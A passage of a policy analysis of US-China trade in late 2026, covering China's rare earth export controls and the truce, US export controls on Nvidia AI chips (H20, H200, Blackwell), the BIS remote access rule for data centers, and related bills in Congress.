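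Gracelin Baskaran and Max Martin of CSIS reached a bleaker conclusion in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026), they found that US rare earth imports were still nearly 75% below their level before the restrictions, and that China's selective controls hit the United States and Japan hardest. The most likely reason this differs from the magnet figures is that the two counts cover different goods. Many magnets contain little or none of the heavy rare earths that China controls most tightly, while a count of metals and compounds would show the effect of those controls more directly.

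Prices and shipments of the heavy elements suggest the same, though this evidence is weaker. Particle.news' *U.S. and China Consider Extending Rare‑Earths Truce*, an automated digest of news reports, puts Chinese exports of yttrium, dysprosium and terbium at about half their level before the controls. It also reports that outside China, dysprosium and terbium cost four to five times as much as before, and yttrium roughly 140 times as much.

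All three elements fall under the April 2025 controls, so the shortage is not evidence that China broke its promise to pause the October 2025 controls. It does contradict the White House's claim that general licenses would amount to the "de facto removal" of the older restrictions. *China Pauses Some Rare Earth Export Curbs While Retaining Levers of Control* (2025), from the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, had warned within two weeks of the summit that Beijing was keeping its most powerful means of pressure.

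China's worldwide rare earth export totals are of little help here because they don't separate American buyers from the rest. Exports fell 8.7% by weight in the first ten months of 2026, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Китай сократил экспорт редкоземельных металлов на 8,7%* (2026). Global Times' *China's foreign trade rises 20% in first 10 months of 2026* (2026) reported that their value in October was 45% higher than a year earlier. Higher prices may explain part of the difference.

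The worldwide pause also did not protect American allies from new restrictions. China tightened limits on rare earth sales to Japanese companies in January 2026, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi made remarks about Taiwan. A magnet shortage at a Japanese manufacturer can also hold up its American customers.

Some defenders expected the truce to help later by giving the United States time to find other suppliers. Herndon predicted in *The Rare Earth Pause* that by November 2026 China would still have leverage, but that it would not hit "anywhere near as hard". Baskaran sees movement in that direction. She argued in *China's rare earth clampdown backfired*, an interview with the trade publication MINING.COM, that China's restrictions had pushed governments to coordinate investment in mines and processing plants outside the country. The United States has signed more than 40 agreements on critical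 minerals in Trump's second term, though she said most are not legally binding.

Herndon's timetable was too optimistic. Analysts cited by MiningMX in September 2026 still expected alternative supply chains to take years, and the Trump–Xi summit that month made no progress on the mineral restrictions, according to Fulco's *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit*.

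Chinese commentators presented the extensions of November 2026 as a favor to Washington. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy under MOFCOM, called the extension for gallium and related materials "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Baskaran and Martin instead called for stronger enforcement mechanisms before the next round of talks. The published terms would be hard to enforce because they set annual tonnages for soybeans but none for rare earths.

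## Whether AI chip controls are now a bargaining chip

Advanced AI chips need a license for export to China whoever the buyer is, so suspending the Affiliates Rule did not open the Chinese market to them. BIS introduced that requirement in October 2022 and based it on a chip's performance and destination.

The requirement also covers Chinese companies abroad, as BIS confirmed in guidance explained in the legal briefing *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). Sellers need a license to ship advanced chips anywhere outside the United States if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A seller would therefore need a license to ship these chips to a Malaysian subsidiary of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, with or without the Affiliates Rule.

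The rule makes more difference for goods that the chip controls don't cover, such as weaker chips, older chipmaking tools and spare parts. While it is suspended, a seller can often send these without a license to an unlisted subsidiary of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, but not to SMIC itself, which BIS listed in 2020. A separate control still covers supplies for factories that make advanced chips.

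The rule would also reach some companies abroad that have no clear Chinese parent. Suppose company C from the earlier example, in which one listed firm holds 30% and another holds 25%, is based in Hungary. Neither owner has a majority, so a test based on the parent's headquarters might miss C, but the Affiliates Rule adds the two stakes.

### From the H20 to the H200

BIS ranks AI chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Three chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer, have been central to the dispute. The figures below are approximate and come from Nvidia's specifications.

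| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | US policy on sales to China, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 GB/s | Case-by-case review |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 GB/s | Case-by-case review |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 8,000 GB/s | Presumption of denial |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, to stay within the limits BIS set in 2023. In April 2025, days after China announced its April controls, the US government told the company it now needed a license for the H20 too, because the chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia warned that this would cost it up to $5.5 billion. In July the government promised to grant the licenses.

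Lutnick tied the reversal to the agreement on rare earth magnets, and Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip" that Washington had used in the Geneva and London talks. But MOFCOM said Washington had made the reversal on its own initiative. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had also lobbied for the reversal and met Trump shortly before it.

Under terms Trump added in August, Nvidia and its rival AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from licensed sales to China. The arrangement was legally doubtful, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for license applications. It also brought in little money. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

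Before the Busan meeting, Trump said he might discuss Blackwell, then Nvidia's most advanced generation of chips, with Xi. Afterwards he said they had talked about chips but not Blackwell, and that China would talk to Nvidia directly about buying chips. According to The Wall Street Journal, senior officials including Secretary of State Marco Rubio had advised against offering Blackwell. Neither government's account of the Busan deal includes a relaxation of AI chip controls.

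The relaxation came six weeks later, on 8 December 2025, when Trump announced that he had told Xi he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the US government. He said Xi had responded positively, but named nothing that China would do in return.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. BIS attached several conditions:

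- The exporter must show that the sales will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need.
- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer must screen its own cloud customers, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

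The presumption of denial still applied to stronger chips, to Chinese companies' sites abroad and to chips shipped to China from anywhere but the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips must pass through the United States on their way to China. They incur a 25% tariff when they enter the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). This route makes the testing possible and lets the US government collect its share through an import tariff, avoiding the ban on export taxes.

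The Affiliates Rule has some bearing on advanced chips because of the H200 policy. An exporter must certify that no buyer-based control prohibits the sale, which should rule out companies on the Entity List. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, an unlisted subsidiary of such a company can qualify for case-by-case review, although BIS can still refuse.

Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing then became the main obstacle by restricting imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, then said the company had stopped shipping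 them, AsiaOne reported. Kress gave no reason, but the Chinese import limits are the most likely one because American policy had not changed.

### The remote access rule

Chinese companies could also lawfully use advanced chips they could not buy, such as Blackwell chips, by renting time on them in data centers abroad. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

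The remote access rule closes much of this gap. BIS released it on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and it took effect on the day of the meeting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule regulates the supply of chips to the data center. A seller anywhere in the world needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

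That threshold equals about 760 H200s or 330 B200s, a small part of a large AI data center. It applies to the combined capacity of data centers that work as one system, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading Chinese customers across them. The requirement can also arise after the chips are sold, for instance if an operator that bought them to serve European customers later rents them to a Chinese company. Data centers that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about whether those earlier arrangements were legal could be challenged.

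The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even when no Chinese customer is involved. BIS cited the risk that buyers there would divert chips to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt as long as the seller reports the shipments, so an American cloud company can equip its data center in Malaysia without the license a Malaysian competitor would need.

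While the rule tightens some controls, it also repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration that BIS had declined to enforce since May 2025.

China objected the next day. MOFCOM said the restrictions departed from the consensus between the two presidents and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The threat came only days before the summit (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026).

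A week after this warning, MOFCOM extended the pause on gallium and related materials anyway. Beijing apparently did not think the remote access rule was worth ending the truce over, at least not before January.

### Two readings of the chip decisions

These events may mean that AI chip controls are now negotiable, and that Padilla's remark about a "tradable item" applies to them as well. If so, the United States would likely relax them in return for Chinese concessions, avoid new restrictions just before summits and eventually negotiate over Blackwell chips. Alternatively, Washington may bargain over older chips but set its core controls on security grounds. In that case, the limits on the best chips would likely hold however the talks are going, and BIS would likely close loopholes even when this angers Beijing.

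The H20 decision fits the first reading best, since two cabinet members said publicly that the chip had been part of the bargaining. They had a motive for saying so, because nothing about the H20 had changed between April and July, and a trade was easier to defend than a mistake. But their account is hard to reconcile with a policy based only on security. Either the government gave up a real security purpose for something else, or the ban was a bargaining tool from the start.

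It is less clear that H200 access was part of a bargain. AsiaOne describes the licensing arrangement as negotiated between Washington and Beijing, and Trump announced it as a message to Xi. But no Chinese concession is publicly known, and Beijing went on to block most of the chips. A government that had made concessions for access would be unlikely to do that, although it might value the freedom to admit a few chips while protecting its own chipmakers.

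The American gains are easier to identify. Nvidia had lobbied for the H200 decision for months, and the government took a 25% share, which would be at most about $600 million on the last reported quarter's sales. Officials also argued that selling older chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but that strategic argument does not explain why the government should take a cut. The decision therefore looks mainly like a concession to Nvidia that also raises revenue for the government.

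Washington can withdraw a concession to a company without breaking a promise to Beijing, and it receives no rare earths in return for such a concession. Pressure to relax the controls further would then depend more on Nvidia's influence in the White House than on China's control of minerals.

Blackwell and the remote access rule fit the security reading. Trump and Xi met in Busan and three more times in 2026, and the presumption of denial for Blackwell stayed in place through all four meetings. The timing of the remote access rule is also hard to explain if Washington's priority was keeping Beijing satisfied before Shenzhen. Poor coordination does not explain the rule either. The Affiliates Rule reportedly surprised Treasury officials, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote access rule themselves, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues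 Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

Their authorship can also support the opposite conclusion. Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the trade talks with China, and he now has a new restriction to offer before the truce expires on 10 January. Washington traded away the chip-design software controls in the same way in 2025. BIS is taking comments on the remote access rule until 19 January, and the deadline for existing data centers comes a month later, so it could still soften or delay the rule as part of another extension. That would repeat what happened with the Affiliates Rule and remove the best evidence for the security reading. By early December, there was no public sign of such an offer.

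For now, the record fits a policy of protecting the most advanced chips and negotiating over the generation behind them, more often with Nvidia than with Beijing. Its weakness as a security policy is that the boundary between the two groups moves. The H200's TPP is more than three times the limit BIS set in 2023, and the chip was protected until December 2025. Once newer chips replace Blackwell at the top of Nvidia's range, the company can make the same case for selling Blackwell.

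### Bills in Congress

Congress is close to making that harder. In 2025, the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, Republican Senator Jim Banks's proposal to give American buyers of advanced chips priority over Chinese buyers. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and it was dropped from the annual defense bill. BIS later built the act's main principle into the H200 policy, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

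Lawmakers tried again in 2026 with three bills. Their plan to attach them to the defense bill drew a protest from Beijing in July, as reported by Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the defense bill by mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, compared them. The three chip bills would do the following, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*:

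- **AI OVERWATCH Act:** ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips, and restrict remote access through data centers abroad.
- **Chip Security Act:** make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- **MATCH Act:** restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, after giving allied governments 150 days to align their own controls.

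The AI OVERWATCH Act would limit the president most directly, because Trump could no longer offer Beijing or Nvidia permission for Blackwell sales while the ban lasted. Before licensing weaker AI chips, the Commerce Department would also have to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply or give unauthorized users remote access. Banks presents the bill as writing Trump's own policy into law, and it would indeed leave H200 sales possible.

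The limits are weaker than they look. If Trump signed the bill around the end of 2026, an 18-month ban could expire in mid-2028, about half a year before his term ends. If Congress's power to block licenses works as it does for arms sales, Congress would have to pass a resolution, which the president could veto. The Chip Security Act may also take effect slowly. The version that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, according to a clause quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert.

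The bills have support from both parties, unlike the 2025 letter on the Affiliates Rule, which only Democrats signed. Senate Democrats pressed Trump on AI export controls during Xi's visit in September, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), and Warren backs all three bills. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach them to the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

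On 4 December, the final text was still unpublished, and the bill needed votes in both chambers and Trump's signature. As their supporters describe them, none of the three measures would restore the Affiliates Rule or stop the president from suspending it again.
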